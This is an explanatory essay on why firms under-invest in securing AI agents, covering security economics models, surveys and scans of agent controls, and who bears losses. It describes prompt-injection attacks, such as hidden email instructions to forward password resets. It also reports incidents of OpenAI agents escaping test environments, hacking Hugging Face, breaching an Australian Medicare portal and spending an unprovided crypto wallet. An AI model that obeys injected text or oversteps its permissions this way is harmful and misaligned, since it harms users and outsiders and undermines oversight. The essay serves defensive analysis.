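# Why firms under-invest in securing AI agents, and what could change their incentives

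## What does it mean to under-invest in the security of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools and accounts, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a shop's agent can look up an order, decide whether the customer is owed a refund and send the money, whereas a chatbot only explains the refund policy. Firms now give agents access to email, payments, source code and customer records, and an attacker who takes control of an agent gets the same access.

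How much a firm should spend to prevent that is a question in security economics, which studies the incentives of the people who build, buy, defend and attack computer systems. A firm acting sensibly in its own interest may spend too little. Possible reasons are that others bear part of the loss, buyers cannot tell how secure an agent is, competition rewards speed, and the law often leaves victims to bear their own losses. Testing these explanations requires some idea of what "too little" means, which depends on what can go wrong with an agent and what it costs to prevent.

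### How attackers turn an agent against its user

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the other parts as tools, outside sources of data, a memory and some way of planning. The owner sets a goal, such as keeping a server running, and the agent picks the steps. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of the job.

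Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. In one of them, a stranger has written a last line in white text on a white background, telling any assistant that reads it to end its reply with a pancake recipe. The worker gets the summary with a recipe underneath. The stranger did this just by sending an email, without stealing a password or breaking into the mail server.

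The trick works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats one as the other. A language model has no such separation. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by training the model to give some text priority or by marking which parts are data. David C thinks prompt injection may never be eliminated as completely as SQL injection can be, and that the system's owner has to manage the remaining risk.

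The pancakes are harmless because the assistant can only write to its own user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the combination of abilities that makes the same trick dangerous: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger can write, and a way to send information out. In his example, an email tells the assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. This theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three abilities. The third is hard to remove, because even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can send stolen data out in the request. An agent with power to act can also do damage without sending the attacker any data, for instance by paying a false invoice or deleting files.

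### Who can take precautions, and what they cost

Several parties affect how safe an agent is. The model provider trains and supplies the AI model. The agent developer builds an agent product on that model, and may be the same company as the model provider. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in its own systems or with its customers, and the user is the person who gives the agent tasks. Outsiders are everyone else whom a compromise can hurt, such as people whose messages are in the user's mailbox.

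Providers and developers can test a model or agent before release by attacking it themselves, and can train it to resist the attacks that succeed. Most other precautions need the deployer's cooperation, even when the developer has built them in.

Narrow permissions come first, because they limit what a successful attack can achieve. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of permissions that are too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe a hypothetical company that, to reduce friction, gives its purchasing agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look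 normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. David C relays a rule that would have helped, which is that when an agent processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the privileges one would give that stranger.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems and credentials. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which an automatic safety filter let a coding agent start a malicious process and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. He agreed with the researcher behind the case that an agent that may attract attackers is safe only in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside. Human approval means that a person must approve risky steps, such as payments, before the agent takes them. Logging records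 what the agent read and did, so that staff can spot an attack early or reconstruct it afterwards.

Filters that look for malicious instructions are the easiest precaution to buy, but they are weak on their own. Willison notes that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If an attacker sends twenty differently worded attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

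Besides money, these precautions take staff time and make agents less useful. An agent that needs approval before each payment saves less labour, and one that cannot read outside mail is of little use to a sales team. Logs of long chains of agent activity are bulky and repetitive, and somebody has to read them. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the uses firms buy them for. So a deployer that declines a precaution may be careless, or may have weighed the drawbacks and found them too great, and it takes some economics to tell which.

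### Incentives as a cause of insecurity

Until about 2000, specialists mostly treated insecurity as a technical problem that better access controls and fewer bugs would solve. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical flaws do. He opened with the example of cash machine fraud. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint in the United States, it had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

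The European banks had larger budgets and worse protection, so a firm's security budget is a poor guide to whether its incentives are right. The amount of risk the spending removes is what matters. The comparison covers four countries that also differed in other ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of the burden of proof. But Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, points out that bank security technology varies little from country to country while the rules vary a great deal, which makes the rules a plausible cause.

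Anderson's general lesson was that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. Economists call this an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it. In *Economics*, a chapter of his later textbook, Anderson gives the example of a coal fire that warms the owner's house while the neighbour gets the smell and the ash. The owner has no reason to consider the harm to the neighbour when deciding how much coal to burn.

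### How much security is enough

A firm under-invests in security when it spends less than would minimise the total cost to everyone affected, counting both losses and precautions. Measuring the shortfall requires a model of how spending reduces losses, and the usual starting point is *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002).

Their firm has one set of information to protect. If it spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. A breach costs L. (In the original, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all; the example below treats an attack as certain.) Spending an amount z lowers the probability of a breach to S(z). Each further dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum brings the risk to zero. One of the simplest functions that behaves this way is

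S(z) = v / (az + 1)

where a measures how productive security spending is. The firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, S(z)L + z. It should go on spending for as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop where the two are equal, which happens when vaL / (az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

When vaL is 1 or less, the best amount is zero.

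Suppose a company is about to let an agent handle its customer mail. Let v be 0.4 and a be 1 per $100,000, so that the first $100,000 halves the risk and halving it again takes another $200,000. If a breach would cost the company $1 million, vaL is 4 and its square root is 2, so the company should spend $100,000, which leaves a 20% chance of a breach. Now suppose a breach would also cost outsiders $3 million, which the company would not have to pay. With the full $4 million in the formula, vaL is 16 and the best amount to spend is $300,000, which leaves a 10% chance.

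| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Company's expected cost, including spending | Outsiders' expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $100,000 (best for the company) | 20% | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| $300,000 (best for everyone) | 10% | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| $900,000 | 4% | $940,000 | $120,000 | $1,060,000 |

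The company under-invests by $200,000, which leaves the company and outsiders together $200,000 worse off in expectation than they could be. Its managers have still made the best choice for the company, because at $100,000 the last dollar they spend saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss. That dollar also saves outsiders three dollars, but those savings don't appear in the company's accounts. If the managers spent $300,000, the company's own expected cost would rise to $400,000, the same as if it had bought no security. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this outcome "rational underinvestment".

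In the bottom row, spending $900,000 cuts the risk to 4% but leaves the company and outsiders together worse off than the company's selfish choice does. A company can therefore spend too much on security, even when every outsider's loss is counted.

### The 37% ceiling and the limits of the model

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of breach functions they study, the best spending is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. For the function used above, the limit is 25%, and the company's best spending equals that limit, at $100,000 against an expected loss of $400,000.

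A manager could easily misuse this rule by applying it only to the company's own expected loss. That gives a ceiling of about $147,000, less than half of the $300,000 that would be best for everyone. The full expected loss of $1.6 million gives a ceiling of about $590,000, well above $300,000. The 2002 paper left externalities out and named them as a gap to fill. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, report that later work added them, that mathematicians have extended the 37% result to many more breach functions, and that other researchers have found cases where it fails. The justified share can also exceed 37% when there are fixed costs, such as when a firm must buy a whole isolation or logging system before it gets any benefit.

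Other assumptions of the model fit agents only loosely. It assumes a firm knows its vulnerability and potential loss, yet Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. Firms can also learn little from each other because, as Moore notes, many don't disclose attacks unless the law requires it, and those that do disclose them tend to leave out the cost. The model covers a single period, while an agent's tools and permissions change from month to month. It also assumes that security spending reduces the chance of a breach but not the size of the loss. But narrow permissions help in large part by limiting the loss, which may be a better use of money when prompt injection is so hard to stop.

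The worked example's most serious omission is that attackers react to defences. A criminal who meets a well-defended firm may simply move on to a weaker one. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025), a survey of the field, cites several studies in which one firm's strong security makes its less protected neighbours more attractive targets. Part of such a firm's spending then shifts risk to others, and the firm could spend more than is best for everyone. Because externalities can push spending in either direction, showing that firms under-invest in securing agents requires evidence about who gets hurt. The worked example shows only how large the gap could be if outsiders bear most of the loss.

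A breach alone is weak evidence that a company under-invested. In the example above, about 10 of every 100 companies that spent the ideal $300,000 would still suffer a breach, compared with about 20 of every 100 that spent the inadequate $100,000. Someone who thought a company equally likely to have spent either amount, and then learned it had been breached, should raise the probability that it under-spent from 50% to only 67%. Stronger evidence would be that the company skipped a precaution costing less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, including harm to outsiders. One plausible example is a company that lets an email assistant write to every inbox when the assistant needs only one.

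## How large is the gap between agent adoption and agent security?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. It is harder to establish how well firms protect their agents, because most of the figures come from surveys by companies that sell security products, and the more careful sources each cover only part of the question.

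### Signs that controls lag behind

*TrendAI flags agentic AI risks in enterprise deployment* (Knowles, 2026) reports a survey by the security company TrendAI in which 67% of respondents had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called their concerns "extreme" and said their organisations had overridden them to keep up with competitors and internal demand. The smaller figure is better evidence that organisations put adoption ahead of security, because people who felt pressure may not have given in to it. The question about pressure also covered AI of every kind, not just agents.

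*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an October survey in which 70% of respondents said they let AI take actions that "would have required human approval a year ago". Even a small change fits that description, so the 70% could include both a shop that stops checking refunds under $20 and a bank that lets an agent rewrite its firewall rules alone. About three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

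Of the same respondents, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems use their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least popular answer. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that firms put off restricting a useful agent until they understand it better, and then rarely do it.

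*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security. About 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access required. About 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents.

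In EMA's survey, 65% of respondents had seen agents act outside their intended scope, with 29% reporting a measurable impact. A hijacked agent and an agent that misread its instructions both count, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

Part of the problem may be how firms divide up the work. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey for Splunk, a monitoring company that Cisco owns. In the survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly assigned responsibility for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was in charge of it. Anderson's warning about systems where the people who could prevent a failure are not the ones who suffer from it can therefore apply inside a single company. A sales team may benefit from an agent while leaving the risks to a security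 team that had no say in buying it.

### Signs of caution

Other surveys suggest that security concerns do restrain firms. Apono, which sells access-management software, found that such concerns had slowed agent projects, subjected them to extra review or narrowed their scope at 98% of respondents' organisations. But *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most of these effects were moderate, with 77% of respondents describing moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny and 21% describing significant delays or reduced scope. A firm that added one review meeting and then approved everything would count towards the 98% and could also count towards TrendAI's 67%, so the two results are compatible.

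In EMA's survey, firms had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots, and security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. Stopping a pilot does not always remove the danger, however. EMA found that firms had failed to clean up many of the abandoned pilots, which had credentials and access to live systems.

The technology publication VentureBeat asked firms whether they let agents change live systems with only automated checks. Among firms that deploy autonomous agents, 56% in August 2026 already allowed some of these changes or were building towards allowing them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb (2026) notes in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the August sample included more people with the final say on purchases, but the share allowing these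 changes or building towards them also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%.

Some of this large one-month swing towards caution may still come from a change of sample, because VentureBeat surveyed different, self-selected people each time. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. So many firms are unlikely to have adopted the same product within weeks, and the two groups of respondents probably differed in ways besides their job titles.

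Large companies also say they are spending on the problem. In a Vanson Bourne survey described in Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), security, privacy, governance and compliance was the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%. Strong governance and access controls were among the top priorities for 45% of respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. Yet 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, so heavy spending may not have produced good controls yet.

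### How much weight the surveys can bear

| Survey | Respondents | Commercial interest | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, March 2026 | 3,700 business and IT decision-makers in 23 countries | Sells security software | Knowles |
| October 2026 survey on agent permissions | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Commentary from Illumio, which sells security software | Zorz |
| EMA, reported September 2026 | 202 technology and security leaders | Cequence, which commissioned it, sells security software | Mascellino |
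| Splunk, October 2026 | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Sells monitoring and security software | Palmer |
| Apono, December 2025 | 250 senior security professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees | Sells access management | Mitchell |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | Publishes technology news and research | Plumb |
| Vanson Bourne, reported November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Commentary from Avanade, an IT consultancy | Pogorelec |

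Most of these companies profit when managers worry about AI security. They can sell protection if firms are thought to deploy agents carelessly, or a product that lets firms go ahead if fear is thought to be holding them back. This commercial interest doesn't make their figures false, but it influences which questions they ask and which answers they put in the press release. All 250 professionals in Apono's survey agreed that attacks on agent workflows would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks, so the question probably invited a yes.

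People who answer a security company's questionnaire may worry about security more than other managers do, and surveying 3,700 of them instead of 300 does not remove that difference. Small samples also add random error. Even if EMA had picked its 202 respondents at random, its 65% figure would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points.

Contrasts within a survey are more informative than the headline figures, because the same people answered both questions. For example, 84% claim visibility, but only 49% can audit every action. That gap is hard to explain by worried respondents exaggerating their problems. Many managers seem to overrate their controls.

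None of the surveys measures how much firms spend on securing agents. Vanson Bourne's 47% is the share of firms that named a broad area of heavy investment, without amounts. VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, and the share choosing human review barely changed between July and August (31% and 30%), even though support for keeping human approval doubled. PwC's *Digital Trust Insights* covers security budgets, and AI was the most common budget priority, at 36%. But the AI security capability that security leaders most often prioritised, at 48%, was threat hunting, which means using AI to look for intruders. A firm can therefore spend heavily on AI for defence without spending anything to restrict its own agents.

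### Official statistics, public documents and scans

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) comes from the UK government, which has no product to sell. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, choosing them to represent the whole economy. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* judged the figures clear and insightful but asked the government to state margins of error more plainly.

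Only 21% of the businesses had adopted any AI tools, compared with 45% of large ones. Among businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Since that group includes businesses that had not yet started using AI, the share among actual users may be higher than 24%, but it would be only about 35% even if every business with such practices was already using AI.

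The survey covers AI tools in general, and a firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot needs special precautions less than one with an agent in its payment system. Weak controls are also common outside AI. Only 47% of all businesses used two-factor authentication, and only 30% monitored user activity. Some of the gap around agents may just reflect the general weakness of business security, although agents can do more damage.

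Staufer and colleagues searched public documents on 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. They found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for nine, defences against prompt injection for seven and testing by outsiders for three. For nine agents, they found no documented guardrails. A developer may have protections it does not describe, and only four of the 30 agents' developers sent the researchers substantive comments. Seven of the 13 agents built for business workflows had guardrails that customers could set up but no documented sandboxing. Firms that deploy those products have to supply much of the protection themselves.

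Scans of the internet don't rely on what firms choose to disclose. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, and 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, such as one for searching a customer database. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet and tried to connect to each. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a login, so anyone who found the address could use them.

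Many of those servers had little worth stealing. Most of the open ones that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer-records system that its owner had mistakenly left without a login. It exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The security researcher Nicolás Padilla went further by testing how servers behave. His July audit of 414 servers, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way to let a program into an account without giving it the password. A server without OAuth may still restrict access. In Zhou and colleagues' scan, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but two-fifths of those required a fixed key or token. Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection flaws. These are preventable, so they are better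 evidence of neglect than a prompt injection would be.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. It could equally mean that many were short-lived experiments, as Zhou and colleagues' selection suggests. Neither scan could reach the servers inside company networks, where much of the valuable data is stored.

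### What has gone wrong so far

Much of the public record of agent incidents comes from one company, OpenAI. In September 2026 it issued the first reports under a new disclosure framework, as Forlini described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). By 16 October its disclosures page listed 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task. In another, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

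Forlini classes all 19 incidents as misalignment, which here means that a model ignored instructions or took actions its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. No outside attacker caused them. The best-known case began the same way. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

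The breach of an Australian government portal is a useful case because its timeline is public. In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence that personal information had been accessed.

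OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI evidently had the records it needed to find the breach, but nobody checked them in time to stop the agent or warn the victim promptly.

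How a company classifies an incident can affect how soon others hear of it. In a statement reported in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It had treated an earlier incident involving a wiki as misalignment, and acknowledged that its disclosure practices for misalignment needed to expand. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

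These numbers don't reliably show how OpenAI compares with other firms, because a company that never reviewed its old logs would have nothing to report. The cases also come largely from a developer's research and testing, so they can't show how well an ordinary business protects its email assistant. They do show that better containment was possible, and OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. Whether it should have done so sooner depends partly on how much the models gained from live access, which outsiders cannot easily judge.

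Evidence of attacks on agents is thinner, and much of it comes from researchers who found a weakness before any known criminal did. Staufer and colleagues list security incidents or reported concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious web page could give commands to Comet, an agent that Perplexity built into a browser, and that a crafted web address could extract data from services connected to Comet. An intruder could have reached the exposed customer records that Zhou and colleagues found without a prompt injection or a stolen password. The under-reporting that Moore describes may also keep successful attacks out of the record.

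A sandbox or a narrow set of permissions limits the damage from both a hijacked agent and one that misbehaves unprompted. The two risks still need separate counts, because the number of attacks depends on what criminals can gain and could rise quickly once agents control more money, even if the models behave better.

### From missing controls to under-investment

Sources other than vendors also suggest that many firms run agents without basic controls. The UK survey found that few businesses have security practices for AI, and the internet scans found thousands of servers without a login. The vendors' evidence, the survey and the scans have different weaknesses, so a single bias is unlikely to explain all the findings.

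However, a missing control does not prove under-investment. A company whose agent only sorts its own meeting notes may be right not to pay for a full audit trail. To judge whether the 51% of organisations that cannot audit every action are under-investing, we would need to know what auditing would cost each of them, how much loss it would prevent and who would otherwise suffer that loss. None of the surveys or scans provides this. The exposed customer database comes closest, because a login costs little and the people in the records had a good deal to lose, but it is one case and its owner had made a mistake.

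The UK survey also suggests why a business might see little reason to spend more. The median business estimated that its most disruptive breach or attack of the past year had cost £0, and even at the 95th percentile the estimate was only £4,000. Most of those breaches were phishing, and few can have involved agents. The figures are also businesses' estimates of their own costs, which may not include costs to their customers or anyone else.

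## Who bears the loss when an agent is compromised?

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer customer emails. The agent can look up orders and write to the shop's suppliers. An attacker hides instructions in a complaint about a broken chair, and the agent follows them. It emails 20,000 customer records to the attacker and sends a timber supplier a malicious file labelled as a revised order. A clerk at the supplier opens the file because it came from the shop's usual address, and the supplier's warehouse shuts for a week.

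| Party | What it may lose | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the shop) | Cost of investigating and notifying customers, lost sales, possible claims | Let the agent see only the order in question, require approval for outgoing files, watch the logs |
| Agent developer | Refunds to the shop, lost contracts, cost of a fix | Make narrow permissions the default, build in isolation and logging |
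| Model provider | Some reputation, perhaps nothing | Train and test the model to resist hidden instructions |
| Customers | Money and time lost to fraud, privacy | Almost nothing, short of shopping elsewhere |
| Supplier | A week's business, cost of cleaning its computers | Scan attachments, limit what one infected computer can reach |

The customers could do the least to prevent the theft, yet they may lose more than the model provider, whose work affects every agent built on its model. Moore describes a similar spread of costs from the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. Equifax did not bear the full cost of any of the resulting harm. Those people faced a risk of fraud, and so did banks and healthcare organisations that had nothing to do with the breach. It also weakened US national security, because the records included the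 finances of government employees with security clearances.

A common answer in law and economics is that the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain why that party is hard to identify for agents. Users often can't detect an agent's defects or change how it works, which suggests that the companies supplying it should bear the loss. But those companies can't foresee how each customer will use the agent. In the furniture example, the developer can easily make narrow permissions the default, but only the shop knows that its agent never needs to send files to suppliers.

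Gabison and Xian suggest that the companies divide liability by contract, once courts and legislators have settled who is liable to begin with. That could work between the shop and the developer. But a contract can't easily include 20,000 customers, or a supplier that nobody expected to become a victim, so what those outsiders recover depends on the law.

### Card fraud in the United States and Britain

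Anderson's 2001 paper opens with cash machine fraud, the best-known evidence that who bears a loss affects how well a system is protected. American banks usually had to bear a disputed loss themselves, and they suffered less fraud than British banks, which could usually leave it with the customer. Moore writes that a British bank would typically answer a complaint by saying the customer must have been careless with the PIN.

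But customers could not have prevented much of the fraud. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson estimated that if a bank with 50,000 staff issued cards and PINs through its branches, staff might steal them about twice every business day. Most of these thefts appeared as "phantom withdrawals" from cash machines near the victim's home. Keeping the PIN secret did not protect customers from a dishonest clerk, but the bank could change how it issued cards.

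Making banks pay lets customers claim refunds for money they withdrew themselves, but the same paper puts the cost of these false claims at only about $15,000 a year for the average American bank.

The comparison is still weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The countries differ in other ways, and their fraud records may not be comparable. A British bank that blamed its customer for a theft could record it as a genuine withdrawal, so the true gap may have been wider than the recorded one. Fraud figures from one country before and after a change in its rules would be better evidence. The comparison is persuasive mainly because the mechanism is plausible, since British banks controlled the system and could refuse to pay when it failed.

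Pushing losses onto customers may also hurt the bank eventually. Gonzalez and Trček use simulation models to argue that putting the burden of proof on customers can backfire in the long run. This fits Anderson's account, in which epidemics of fraud eventually ended the European banks' complacency. If so, the externality partly corrects itself, although customers bear the losses in the meantime. This correction may be weaker for agents than it was for cash machines, because victims may find it harder to tell which firm was responsible. A phantom withdrawal appears on a bank statement, but someone whose address leaks from a furniture shop may never learn where the thief got it.

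### Harm that falls on outsiders

A bank at least has to deal with its angry customers, but the owner of a computer in a botnet may not notice anything wrong. A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely and uses to send spam, infect other machines or flood a website with traffic until it fails. Moore and Anderson observe in *Internet Security* that infected machines often cause trouble for other machines rather than for their own owners.

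In 2000, the economist Hal Varian explained why people spent so little on anti-virus software. A typical virus at the time used the computers it infected to attack the websites of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anderson and Moore summarise his point in *Information Security Economics*. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping her hard disk, but is less likely to pay it to protect a wealthy company.

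An attacker could use a hijacked agent in the same way, having it send malicious files to outsiders while it leaves the deployer's records alone and keeps answering customers. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal also harmed an outsider, although OpenAI's own agent caused it without any attacker's help. Still, the analogy with botnets probably overstates the problem for most businesses. Spam from a stranger's home computer is hard to connect to its owner, but the malicious file in the example came from the shop's own address, so the supplier knows whom to blame and can stop doing business with the shop.

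### When a firm's security depends on its partners

A firm may also fail to protect itself because its partners are unprotected. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) develops this idea with airlines. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

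Their model can describe two firms whose agents work together. Protection costs each firm c. An unprotected firm suffers a direct loss L with probability p, and an unprotected partner passes on a loss of the same size with probability q. Protection removes the direct risk but does nothing about the partner, and being hit twice is no worse than being hit once. Each firm then expects the following cost:

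| | Partner protects | Partner does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | c | c + qL |
| Firm does not protect | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

The firm should protect itself whenever c is below pL if its partner does the same, but only when c is below p(1 − q)L if its partner does not. The second limit is lower because, with probability q, the firm suffers the loss through its unprotected partner even if it protects itself.

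Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.3 and L is $1 million. The two limits are then $200,000 and $140,000. If protection costs $170,000, there are two stable outcomes. When both firms protect themselves, each pays $170,000, and neither wants to stop because going unprotected would raise its expected cost to $200,000. When neither firm protects itself, each expects to lose $440,000. Protecting itself alone would raise a firm's expected cost to $470,000, so neither wants to go first, even though each would save $270,000 if both did.

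The outcome is worse when protection costs $250,000. A firm then saves money by going unprotected, whether its partner protects (an expected cost of $200,000 instead of $250,000) or not ($440,000 instead of $550,000). So neither protects, and each expects to lose $440,000 when each could have paid $250,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

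These two cases need different remedies. At $170,000, the firms only need to trust each other to act, because keeping an agreement to protect is in both their interests. In a larger group, a few members can start the process. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* (2004) works out the smallest coalition whose decision to protect would lead everyone else to follow. Their earlier paper suggests that an airline association could require screening and have its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. A large retailer could likewise refuse to connect with suppliers' agents that lack agreed controls. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) notes that organisations do protect themselves jointly in practice, which most of these models leave out. At $250,000, however, each firm gains $50,000 by breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce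 it.

The incentive to buy protection shrinks further as a network grows. In Kunreuther and Heal's computer version, one infected computer can infect all the others, whereas a bomb can explode only once. A firm with n − 1 unprotected partners will pay at most p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹L for protection. With the numbers above, the most it will pay is $140,000 with one unprotected partner, about $48,000 with four and about $5,600 with ten.

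Agents can pass attacks to one another. A supplier's sales agent can send a quotation containing hidden instructions. A partner's tool can return such instructions in its search results, and an access key that a firm has issued to a partner's agent works equally well for an attacker who hijacks that agent. Logins and filters on outside mail do little against any of these attacks, because the partner is supposed to have access. Malicious text can also spread, since an agent can forward it to any number of others.

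The model fits less well when a firm uses narrow permissions or isolation, which limit the damage whether the malicious text comes from a stranger or a partner. Suppose such protection also halves the chance of a loss through the partner. If it costs $170,000, each firm protects itself whatever the other does. If it costs $250,000, a firm protects itself only if its partner does not, in which case its expected total cost is $400,000 with protection and $440,000 without. One firm then pays for security while the other benefits for free, and their combined expected cost is $600,000, compared with $500,000 if both protected themselves. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) finds similar cases in larger networks, where the incentive to protect can fall as more of the others do so, and concludes that security investment is inefficient even in these cases.

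The case for pessimism about connected agents depends on which precautions firms choose. A firm that treats messages from its partners as untrusted gets more protection for its money and has less reason to wait for those partners to act first.

### Why firms check too little of their agents' work

Some precautions require a person to check what the agent did, for example by reading its logs or approving its payments. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will do too little checking. Agents are becoming cheaper to run, while checking their work still takes skilled people's time. A firm that leaves the work unchecked keeps all the savings and bears only part of the loss if something goes wrong.

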